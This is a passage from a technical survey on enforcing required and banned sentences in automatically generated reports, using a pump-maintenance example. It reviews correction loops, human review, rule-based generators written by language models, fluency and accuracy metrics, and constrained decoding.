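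In each round, code measures the passage and prompts the model to replace words, restructure sentences, or both. The code accepts an edit if the passage keeps enough of its original content and either reaches the target range or moves closer to the middle of it. The loop runs for at most five rounds. A passage counts as a success if it is in the target range.

| Success rate, in % | Single prompt | Loop |
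|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6 | 92.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21.1 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | not tested | 95.0 |

The loop needed fewer than two rounds on average and used about 8,800 to 19,600 tokens per passage, depending on the model. It worked well partly because the errors were predictable. Single prompts produced passages that were too easy at the two lowest levels and too hard at the other three, so the code could correct them in the right direction.

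The study shows that code can steer a model towards a numeric target, but it didn't test required or forbidden sentences. It measured success with the same formulas that the loop was optimising, and didn't check whether people found the passages easier or harder. The single prompts also had to produce a passage from scratch, while the loop started from an existing one.

The content check shows why a sentence rule needs its own test. It combines the shares of names, numbers and keywords that survive an edit:

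> score = 0.45 × names + 0.35 × numbers + 0.20 × keywords

Most edits must score at least 0.72 to pass. A pump report that kept its names and numbers but lost every keyword would score 0.80, so an edit could remove the stop sentence and still pass. Zhou and colleagues also note that the check would accept a change from "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent".

Code can insert the stop sentence, so no loop is needed for that. A loop is more useful for removing a banned phrase, but the model may not make the requested change, or may make others. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a doctor asked a model to remove the second and fourth sentences of an answer to a patient, and it removed only the second. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make a complicated edit to a document and then reverse it. The three best models scored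 between 94% and 97% for similarity to the original after one round trip, and between 71% and 81% after ten. The documents were much longer than a pump report, and the edits were much harder than rewriting a sentence. Still, a developer can protect the rest of the report by sending the model only the sentence that contains the phrase and having code put the new version back.

Using a model as the checker is less promising. In the brain-scan experiment by Fan and colleagues, one method had a language model check and rewrite its own draft. With DeepSeek as the writer, this took 295 seconds per report, compared with 112 for a single draft. The numbers in repeated reports overlapped by only 15%, half as much as without the check, because the rewriting added new material. Among the clinical-trial reports, 11 out of 120 reversed the direction of an effect with the check, compared with 14 without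 it.

### Paraphrasing text that rules have written

Rules can instead write the report, and a network can then make it read more naturally. Wei, Zhou and Leontidis (2020) tried this on short news items in *A Hybrid Natural Language Generation System Integrating Rules and Deep Learning Algorithms*. Their rules turned fields such as subject, verb and date into sentences, and a small network trained on general paraphrases reworded each sentence separately.

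After rewording, the items' average similarity to one another fell from 0.242 to 0.098, but their similarity to the real news stories also fell, from 0.744 to 0.173. Some of that second drop is probably harmless, since any rewording can make a text less similar to the original. But some of it reflects lost meaning, as when a clause saying that social distancing was necessary without a vaccine became "did it require to be a social denial".

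Today's language models write far better English than that network, but they can still change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready. A Claude Haiku model, asked only to correct the grammar, dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The prompt also contained an expert's comments on the essay, which may have encouraged larger changes.

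Even a faithful paraphrase of the stop sentence breaks a rule that requires the exact words. The paraphrasing network could also turn a permitted phrase into the banned phrase "safe to operate". Developers can protect the stop sentence by inserting it after the paraphrasing or by replacing it with a placeholder until the paraphrasing is done. In either case, they must search for the banned phrase after the last step in which a network changes the text.

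### Human review

People can recognise a false assurance in wording that a filter's designers did not anticipate. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human editing reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which still leaves many errors.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced left it in.

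Evidence is mixed on how hard omissions are to notice. *For the record* suggests they are especially hard, because the reviewer has to recognise something that isn't there. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an experiment in which physicians found omissions about as often as factual errors. They also tested language models, which did much worse on omissions than on other errors. They gave the models pairs of medical notes, one complete and one with an error, and measured how reliably a model scored the faulty note lower, where chance is 0.5. The models reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

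Listing the facts that a note should contain and checking them one by one helped, but even then the better of two methods detected only 37% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. A text search can detect without error whether a required sentence is missing, so reviewers can concentrate on contradictions and false assurances.

*For the record* gives an average of 4.5 minutes for editing a draft medical note. At that speed, reviewing 10,000 pump reports a year would take 750 hours, while reviewing only the 500 on overheated bearings would take under 40. If the trigger identifies those 500 correctly, the shorter review covers the reports in which a false assurance is most dangerous.

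Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to decide whether checking is worth the time. In his model, a reviewer should check drafts if the share with an error is above this threshold:

> threshold = time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − time to repair it)

All three quantities are in minutes. If an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, and a missed error wastes 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If a missed error wastes 60,000 minutes of a plant's work, the threshold falls to about one report in 12,000. The formula assumes that the chance that an error is still unfound falls exponentially with time, which is only approximately true.

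The reviewer also needs a realistic idea of how often drafts are wrong. Lijo asked an AI model to check business briefs containing nine figures each. It missed no errors when he told it the writer's true error rate, but when he gave it a rate ten times lower, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment didn't involve people, but a reviewer who has read hundreds of correct pump reports could easily become overconfident too.

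### What testing can show

The figure of 3,000 clean test reports for a failure rate of at most 0.1%, given earlier for prompts, comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is q and the trials are independent, the probability of finding no failure in 3,000 reports is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

> (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

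For a large number of trials n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If there is one failure in the test of 3,000 reports, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

The trials must be independent and resemble the reports the plant will actually issue. If a developer generates 100 reports from each of 30 sets of readings, the total is 3,000, but failures may depend mostly on the readings. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10%.

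A clean result also depends on how well the reviewers can detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials, where "no serious adverse effects" may mean that nobody looked carefully. If reviewers notice only half of all false assurances and find none in 3,000 reports, the true rate could still be about 0.2%.

A developer can read the code that inserts the sentence and searches for the string, and see what it does with any input, so it doesn't need thousands of trials. A few tests of edge cases are enough to catch programming mistakes: a temperature of exactly 90 °C, one just above it, a missing value, a limit in the wrong unit, and a draft that contains "safe to operate".

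## Rule-based generators written by language models

Code around a network can guarantee the pump client's two verbatim rules, but the rest of the report still depends on the network. Hand-written templates remove that risk, but people have to write them. Some researchers have instead had a language model write the rule-based generator as an ordinary program, which then produces the reports without the model.

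### A first version with 113,000 rules

Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, used a language model to write a rule-based generator for WebNLG, a dataset whose inputs are short lists of facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and a value, such as (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) or (Chopin, birth year, 1810). A good text for these two facts would be "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland."

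The language model wrote a separate rule for each combination of relations. A fixed program split each input into combinations it had rules for, applied the rules and joined the results. The texts scored higher on two automatic measures than texts the same model wrote directly. But WebNLG has so many combinations that the system had more than 113,000 rules. A person can read any one of them, but a client who wants to change how reports mention a birthplace may have to edit thousands of rules. The system also needed human-written texts to learn from, and it couldn't handle subject areas that those texts didn't cover.

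### Five roles and a loop

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, replaced the rules with 16 short programs, one for each subject area in WebNLG. The two researchers had earlier developed critic-driven decoding, which leaves the network in charge of the text. Here language models work only on the program, in five roles:

1. The test engineer invents test inputs. It sees every relation in the data with one example of each, and writes inputs in batches of 50 until each relation has at least three tests.
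2. The software architect designs the program as a list of functions and describes what each should do.
3. The software engineer writes the functions one by one.
4. The evaluator runs the program on the tests. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure. If the program produces a text, a language model answers "correct" or "incorrect", depending on whether the text expresses every fact and adds nothing. The evaluator stops after five failures.
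5. The code analyst reads the design, the code and the failed tests. It then either asks the architect for a new design or tells the engineer which functions to rewrite.

The loop ends when the program passes every test or after a maximum of ten rounds for GPT-4.1 and 25 for the other models. Lango and Dušek ran the loop three times for each program and kept the version that passed the most tests, so a finished program may still fail some of them. The loop needs no human-written texts.

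The resulting programs average 168 lines. A typical one groups the facts by subject, turns each group into a clause and polishes the clause into a sentence. The design differs between programs because the architect chooses it. When the researchers imposed a fixed design written by a person, the texts scored worse.

### How good the texts are

Six experts from the researchers' institution looked for errors in 100 WebNLG cases. They compared texts produced by the programs GPT-4.1 had written with texts Llama 3.3 70B wrote directly from a prompt.

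| Texts with the problem, in % | Programs by GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Major hallucination (a fact the data don't support) | 0 | 5 |
| Minor hallucination (such as a misspelt name) | 0 | 7 |
| Missing information | 6 | 6 |
| Poor grammar or hard to read | 19 | 22 |
| Repetition | 2 | 2 |

Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Lango and Dušek acknowledge that the programs can still produce false statements, for instance when a rule words a relation wrongly. The difference in readability is too small to mean much.

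The comparison also favours the programs because GPT-4.1 wrote them, but nobody tested GPT-4.1 at writing the texts directly. In a larger automatic test, Llama 3.3 did both and did better without a program. A language model judged 75% of its direct texts grammatical, compared with 64% of the texts from its programs. The programs also left out facts more often, in 13% of texts compared with 8%. The approach therefore depends on a model that programs well, and current models program much better than any that Lango and Dušek used.

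The automatic test also covered three datasets from GEM, a shared competition for text generators. One contains true facts, one invented people and places, and one real facts with the names swapped.

| Judged by a language model, in % | WebNLG | GEM, true | GEM, invented | GEM, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical: programs by GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 51.7 |
| Grammatical: Llama, prompted | 75.2 | 98.4 | 93.7 | 81.8 |
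| Unsupported facts: programs by GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Unsupported facts: Llama, prompted | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 20.9 |

On grammar, the programs scored almost as high as Llama on WebNLG but 25 points lower on the true GEM facts. Their score hardly changed between the two sets, while Llama's rose by 23 points. Llama 3.3 was also the judge, so it was scoring its own output. But the programs did have a real weakness: they had run without errors on WebNLG, and some failed on GEM because its dates are in a different format.

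The programs did better in the last column. Llama added unsupported facts to a fifth of the texts about swapped names, perhaps because the data contradicted what it had learned in training. A rule-based program doesn't use training data when it generates text, so it reports a bearing reading that would be unlikely given a model's training text the same way as any other.

The programs are also fast. They produced texts for the whole WebNLG test set in seven seconds on a CPU, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a GPU.

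### Finding and changing a line

Lango and Dušek asked two software engineers, one with two years' experience and one with more than ten, to study the code that GPT-4.1 had written. The engineers then saw 25 outputs, each with one word highlighted, and had to identify the line of code that had produced it. An answer counted as correct if removing that line made the word disappear from the text. The engineers got all of them right, in 9.6 seconds on average.

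In a second task, they had to repair the programs behind every text in which the experts had found missing information. They could run the code but had no AI assistant. They fixed every program, almost always within five minutes. They described the code as fully understandable, though it contained some unused parts.

Restoring a missing fact resembles forcing a sentence, and deleting the line of code that produced a word resembles a ban. However, a ban has to hold for every input, and another line may produce the same word when the data change. The researchers also don't report whether the repairs changed any texts that were already correct. Both editors were professional programmers, and the programs they edited described short lists of facts. A generator that has to find patterns in a day of sensor readings would need more code, and its errors would be harder to trace.

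### The pump rules as code

In a generated program, the pump client's two rules might look like this:

```python
def write_report(temp, limit, vibration):
    parts = [describe_temperature(temp, limit),
             describe_vibration(vibration)]
    if temp > limit:
        parts.append("Stop the pump before inspection.")
    report = " ".join(parts)
    if "safe to operate" in report:
        raise ValueError("Banned phrase in report")
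    return report
```

The first `if` adds the stop sentence, and the second halts the program with an error message if the banned phrase appears. The same lines would also work if wrapped around a neural generator. The client gains from the rule-based version because `describe_temperature` and `describe_vibration` are also code, so a developer can read them and list every sentence they can produce. If one of them is "The pump can keep running", the developer deletes it.

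This gives the client some control over a banned meaning, which no text search can provide. As with hand-written templates, a person can read all the wording in advance. Reiter counts this among the main advantages of rule-based systems, which developers can test and audit. The check can miss a forbidden assurance in a technician's free-text comment, if the report includes one. Two harmless sentences may also together imply the assurance, such as "All readings are normal" followed by "No action is required."

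The loop would need changes to accommodate the client's rules. Its evaluator rejects any text with information that isn't in the input, and the stop sentence isn't one of the readings, so a correct pump program might fail its tests. The developer could add the required action to the input as another fact, or insert the rule by hand after the loop has finished. But if the plant installs a new sensor and the developer runs the loop again, the new program won't contain the hand-written rule unless somebody puts it back.

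The developer can catch this by adding edge cases of the stop rule to the loop's tests. Ordinary code can check for the sentence, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Lango and Dušek didn't include such tests.

### Similar systems in 2026

The closest work from 2026 applies the same idea to business software and data analysis. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company XY.AI Labs, have a language model write short functions that fit into tested templates. Each function must pass four stages before use: a security scan, a check of its syntax and types, a trial run, and a comparison of its results with known correct ones. If a function fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.

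The system completed 96% of 400 tasks that involved choosing a software function and filling in its inputs. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens. Beyond about 17 transactions, this was less than calling the model for each one. A plant with 10,000 pump reports a year would pass that point on its first day. For the comparison with known results, the developer could supply reports that follow the client's rules.

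Some inputs still required a language model at run time. Trooskens and colleagues had their program call one only to read badly scanned invoices from hundreds of suppliers. A pump report that summarises technicians' handwritten notes would need the same arrangement, and the client would lose some of the control the program was meant to provide.

Stored programs can also become outdated. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes programs that a model writes from a description of the data and that users then run on new files. One ranks bird species by the damage they cause to aircraft. If the cost column has a new name in next year's file, the program stops with an error. If the costs are in thousands of dollars instead, it returns a wrong figure without warning. A pump program would likewise report a wrong temperature without warning if the input were in the wrong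 unit.

Pawlak and colleagues suggest keeping the original description of the data, including the usual range of each value, and comparing each new file with it. A bearing temperature of 205 would trigger a warning if it had always been between 40 and 100. They haven't tested this, and the comparison would miss a fault code that keeps its name but changes its meaning.

### Clients who don't read code

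The editing test involved programmers, but the people who want sentence rules are often lawyers, editors or plant managers. A client can now describe a change in plain language and have a model write the code, which users of the editing tools that Reiter criticised could not do. Somebody still has to judge whether the new code is right.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well people can check AI-generated code from an explanation. Ten marketing and sales professionals read plain-language accounts of eight data analyses that a model had programmed. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the best three participants earned a bonus. Even so, they didn't reliably detect any of the flaws. One analysis was meant to cover prices from $800 to $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a second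 survey, eight of nine people noticed this flaw when the explanation listed the steps separately.

The participants were better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones, which suggests that a rule requiring a sentence may be hard to check. But most of the tasks involved statistics, and a rule such as "if the temperature is above the limit, add this sentence" is far easier to check than statistical work.

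Feedback in plain language can improve rules quickly, but it can have side effects. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had a model write search patterns that find personal information in court decisions. They then criticised three of the patterns in one sentence each, explaining, for example, that "1432/03" is a case number and not a quantity. The model revised the rules in 92 seconds, and the score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. The score for demographic details, which nobody had criticised, fell from 40.4 to 37.7.

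One way to limit such damage is to let the model fill in a form instead of writing code. In a system that Pawlak and colleagues built for city officials, the model turns a request for a chart into a short specification, and ordinary software checks that the chart type and the data exist before drawing it. A sentence rule would fit into a form with four fields:

| Reading | Comparison | Value | Sentence |
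|---|---|---|---|
| bearing temperature | above | limit | Stop the pump before inspection. |

The client can read this without knowing Python, and the model can't change anything else in the program. But the form allows only the kinds of rule its developers foresaw.

For other changes, the client can compare reports instead of code. If the program uses no randomness, the same readings always produce the same text, so a developer can run the old and new versions on last year's 10,000 sets of readings and show the client only the reports that differ. After the stop rule is added, those should be the 500 reports on overheated bearings. If the list also includes a report on a healthy pump, or has only 480 reports, the client can see that something is wrong.

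## The cost in fluency and accuracy

A developer can compare old and new reports to find every text that a rule has changed. To judge whether those texts are now worse, the developer has to measure how often the reports follow the rule and how fluent and accurate they are.

### Measuring satisfaction

A text search can measure how often a system obeys a rule about a verbatim sentence. Looser rules can be scored in several ways, with very different results. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) had systems continue short texts while including four given words, such as "router", "Linux", "keyboard" and "server". LLaMa2 70B, which was simply asked to include the words, used at least one of them in 90% of its texts but all four in only 28%. It included about 60% of the words overall, counting inflected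 forms such as "servers".

Checking whether a text follows a rule about meaning requires a classifier or a language model, and different ones give different results. In the same study, the GeDi system produced the requested positive or negative tone in 98% of texts according to one classifier and 81% according to another. A client who bans a meaning should therefore use more than one classifier or model to measure how often it still appears.

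### Measuring fluency

The cheapest measure of fluency is perplexity, which a program calculates from the probabilities that a language model gives to the text:

> perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

Lower is better. But perplexity also penalises rare words, which technical reports are full of. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects for this by subtracting each token's log-probability without any context:

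> SLOR = average log p(token | text so far) − average log p(token alone)

A higher SLOR is better. Suppose the words in a chatty sentence have an average natural log-probability of −3 in context and −8 without it, and those in a sentence about bearing vibration average −4 and −11. The chatty sentence has the better perplexity, 20 against 55. The vibration sentence has the better SLOR, 7 against 5, because its words are rare but fit together well.

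The choice of fluency metric can reverse a ranking. When Lorandi and Belz tested control of tone, the language model Falcon 40B had a much worse perplexity than a smaller fine-tuned system (1,911 against 75) but a slightly better SLOR.

Human ratings are more trustworthy, though they depend on what raters are asked. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) report in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* that neural systems in the E2E restaurant competition generally scored well on naturalness, but that some hand-written systems beat some of the neural ones on overall quality.

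### Measuring accuracy

To measure accuracy, someone has to compare each statement with the data. In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024) had 15 people mark missing, added or repeated facts in 30 texts from each of 15 systems on WebNLG, the dataset of short fact lists. The fluency ratings in the table come from an earlier competition.

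| System | Type | Errors in 30 texts | Fluency, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSU Neural NLG | trained network | 25 | 90.1 |
| Baseline-FORGE2020 | rules | 27 | 82.4 |
| DANGNT-SGU | templates | 33 | 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | prompted | 39 | not rated |
| FBConvAI | trained network | 42 | 90.8 |
| NILC | trained network | 86 | 74.9 |

The three rule-based systems averaged 32 errors, the ten trained networks 43 and the two prompted language models 48. But the best network made fewer errors and was more fluent than any rule-based system. The two least fluent systems made the most errors. So a system doesn't have to give up fluency to be accurate. The small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each text had only one rater. The totals also overstate the number of missing facts, because raters marked up to three errors for one fact.

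Raters often disagree about errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared which words different people marked as wrong in translations. Agreement reached at most 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical marks, and it was lower between people and language models. Checking a number against a table is probably easier than judging a translation, but *Input Matters* (2025) still relied on manual marking for language models' summaries of basketball games, citing evidence that automatic metrics do not measure unsupported statements well enough.

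### Why word overlap misleads

BLEU scores a text higher for sharing short word sequences with a human-written one. Suppose the human version is "Bearing temperature is 96 °C and vibration is 4.1 mm/s." The table shows how many words in each of three other texts also occur in the human version. BLEU also counts sequences of two to four words, but single words are enough to show the problem.

| Text | Shared words | Accurate? |
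|---|---|---|
| Bearing temperature is 69 °C and vibration is 4.1 mm/s. | 9 of 10 (90%) | no |
| The human version, followed by "Stop the pump before inspection." | 10 of 15 (67%) | yes |
| The bearing has reached 96 °C, with 4.1 mm/s of vibration. | 6 of 11 (55%) | yes |

The text with the highest score is the only false one. The second text loses a third of its score because it includes the client's sentence, which the human writer had left out. A BLEU score can therefore fall when a rule makes reports more complete, as happened when Elder and colleagues supplied a wording for every fact.

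### How accurate generators are without any rule

How much a rule harms fluency and accuracy depends on what the generator would have written without it, and that text may already contain errors. Reiter (2021), in *Why neural language models don't work well in NLG*, reported that the neural systems of the time made an average of 20 factual errors per basketball story. Many were hard to spot, such as crediting a player with 8 points instead of 12. He wrote that the number would have to fall at least a hundredfold, to one error in five stories, before Arria would consider using such systems.

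Language models have improved on this, but the newer tests use other kinds of report, so the figures don't form a trend. In 2024, Kasner and Dušek tested open models with 7 billion parameters on five kinds of data, including weather forecasts, ice hockey games and phone specifications. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) report in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* that between 76% and 86% of those texts contained at least one error. They trained models with under 2 billion parameters on texts that a larger model had written about similar data. These models made fewer errors on all five kinds of data than models of the same size that were only prompted or were trained on WebNLG. Two language models judged the errors.

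Some recent error rates are much lower. For example, 5% of Llama 3.3's short texts had a major unsupported fact, and 12% of bearing-fault reports had unsupported claims. Stronger models probably do better, but a client needs a count from its own reports. At a 12% rate, a plant that publishes 10,000 reports a year would publish 1,200 with an unsupported claim, even without rules that force or forbid sentences.

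### When a rule costs nothing

If the rule fits the data, enforcing it should do little harm. Suppose a report has a field for the pump's condition, which must be "normal", "warning" or "stop". For the overheated bearing, the network gives "stop" 0.6, "warning" 0.2, "normal" 0.1 and all other words combined 0.1. A mask removes the other words and raises "stop" to 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this holds in general. If the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer, then:

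> p(correct answer with mask) = p(correct answer) / Z

Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step of the correct answer, multiplied across all steps. Z can't exceed 1, so dividing by it never makes the correct answer less probable, unless the mask excludes that answer, in which case the answer's probability is zero.

In the proof, an answer is correct only if it has the required format, which suits a program better than a human reader. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model would normally write "89,000", but a mask blocks the comma and the model writes "890000" instead of "89000". If, after "89", the network gives ",000" a probability of 0.90, "000" 0.06 and "0000" 0.04, blocking the comma raises the probability of "89000" to 0.60 and of "890000" to 0.40. The share of correct answers then rises from 6% to 60% for a program that can't read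 commas, but falls from 96% to 60% for a person, who can also read "89,000".

### When a rule costs fluency

Fluency suffers when required words don't suit the text around them. In Lorandi and Belz's test, BOLT, which steers a network by adding learned amounts to its token scores, had a SLOR (a measure of fluency) of 13.2 when it controlled tone but 9.1 when it had to include four given words. The researchers ran the required-words test on only 35 prompts. Prompted LLaMa2 kept a SLOR of 13.2 with required words, but it left out at least one in 72% of its texts.

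If a pump client requires every report to contain "in accordance with procedure 14", a search may produce "The bearing is at 96 °C in accordance with procedure 14", which wrongly implies that the procedure calls for that temperature.

### When a rule costs accuracy

A rule does the most harm when it forces a sentence that is false or an order that nobody should follow. Suppose the pump has two temperature sensors on the same bearing. One has a damaged cable and reads 196 °C, while the other reads 61 °C. Without a rule, a network might write "The two sensors disagree, so check the wiring." But the client's trigger uses the damaged sensor, so the code adds "Stop the pump before inspection," and a healthy pump goes out of service.

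This report has a satisfaction rate of 100% and reads well. Only an accuracy check that includes the second sensor can find the problem. If the damaged sensor is the only one, the report matches its data completely, but the data are wrong about the pump.

A sensor stuck at 70 °C is more dangerous. When the bearing reaches 96 °C, the reading doesn't trigger the stop sentence, so the report leaves it out, and all three measures still look perfect. Changing the prompt, decoder or template can't help, because all of them receive the wrong number. The developer has to check the sensor readings, for instance by comparing two sensors or flagging a temperature that hasn't changed for hours.

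### Comparing methods under equal conditions

Researchers usually test a new control method on their own choice of data and with their own measures, which makes published scores hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz reran 12 systems on the same four datasets, with 7,231 prompts in total, and scored them all in the same way. Besides required words, they tested control of tone, topic, and both together. Only four systems could handle required words:

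| System | Texts with all four words, % | SLOR | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C BART | 100 | 9.7 | 0.05 |
| Falcon 40B, prompted | 28.8 | 11.6 | 1.5 |
| LLaMa2 70B, prompted | 27.6 | 13.2 | 2.0 |
| BOLT | 26.7 | 9.1 | 289 |

C BART is a small fine-tuned model that revises a text by inserting and replacing words. It was the only system that reliably included all four words, but its SLOR was well below that of the prompted models. Forcing words into unrelated texts seems to have lowered the score, but the systems also use different networks, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the forcing. BOLT was slow and unreliable, and it also wrote poorly.

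Lorandi and Belz could compare eight scores from the original papers with their own results, and five were lower in the rerun. DExperts' score for controlling tone fell from 95% to 51%, which is no better than guessing between positive and negative. The correlation between the original and rerun scores was only 0.31.

The study's ranking is already dated. Lorandi and Belz searched for systems in September 2023 and concluded that specialised methods beat general-purpose language models, but newer models can include hundreds of required words from a prompt alone. They also used no human ratings and no data-to-text tasks. Their finding that a client shouldn't choose a method by its published score is more lasting.

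### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Forcing a stop sentence into a field requires a schema, and researchers have argued since 2024 about whether schemas make models reason worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the dispute with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which tested five models. On arithmetic word problems, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 76% of the time in free text, but 49% when the prompt asked for JSON with a given schema. Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost as accurate with the schema as in free text. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, models were often at least as accurate with OpenAI's and Google's JSON settings as in free text.

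Part of the damage came from the order of the output. In a task of joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5's JSON setting always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer.

Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. He works for .txt, which sells software for structured output. He found that one of the JSON prompts contained no mention of JSON, only an instruction to "use the tool". With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with an enforced structure on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The four-point difference was on the last-letter test, which had only 150 questions, so it could be chance, but Kurt found none of the large losses that Tam and colleagues had reported.

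*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six open models averaged 61.5% on mathematics, science and logic questions when they answered in free text. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered the average to 57.3%, and also enforcing it with a mask lowered it to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost little or no accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano performed well with JSON, but its mathematics score fell from 89% to about 30% when a mask enforced XML. It had filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

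Nguyen and colleagues report more favourable results for masks. With the same prompt and format, they found that masks consistently matched or improved accuracy, by up to 17.4 points when the mask also used knowledge about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. The two studies probably differ partly because they score badly formatted answers differently. Lee and colleagues tried to recover correct answers from badly formatted text, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it. Under the second method, a mask can raise accuracy by repairing the format.

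Both results are compatible with a narrower explanation, that models do worse when a format leaves no room for intermediate steps. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" immediately can do only a fixed number of layers of computation, however long the input is. Under widely believed assumptions, this isn't enough for some problems, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a large network of one-way streets. Writing intermediate steps removes this limit. The CRANE method lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to the answer, which improved accuracy by up to 10 points on symbolic reasoning tests.

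*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-4o mini scored 60% on hard mathematics problems with free reasoning, 51% in JSON mode and 10% when it had to reply with a function call. The last score was so low because the model filled in the answer without writing any reasoning first. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can produce output that fits the schema but gives the wrong answer.

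### Reports that need inference

A pump report that only repeats readings needs little reasoning, so a schema should do it little harm. Inferring a worn bearing from a month of vibration data takes more reasoning. Ordinary code can do some of this work, such as calculating that the temperature is 6 °C above its limit. For the rest, the model should reason before it fills in the fields. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this in one pass. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and then the mask limits which tokens it can choose.

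Another option, which also helps with prose, is to write the text first and format it in a second pass. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B to write directly in the markup language LaTeX, a language model's rating of its writing fell from 56.7 to 49.9 out of 100. Removing the markup before the rating made little difference, so the writing itself had become worse. When the formatting was left to a second pass, the score was 56.2. The second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens and, like a paraphrase, can alter a number or the stop sentence.

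The order of the fields depends on whether code or the model determines their content. The stop sentence can still come first, because code has already checked the trigger and the model doesn't have to work anything out. A diagnosis should follow the reasoning that supports it. If the schema has a field for that reasoning, the developer should remove the field before publication, since it may well contain the phrase "safe to operate" even when the diagnosis is that the pump isn't safe.
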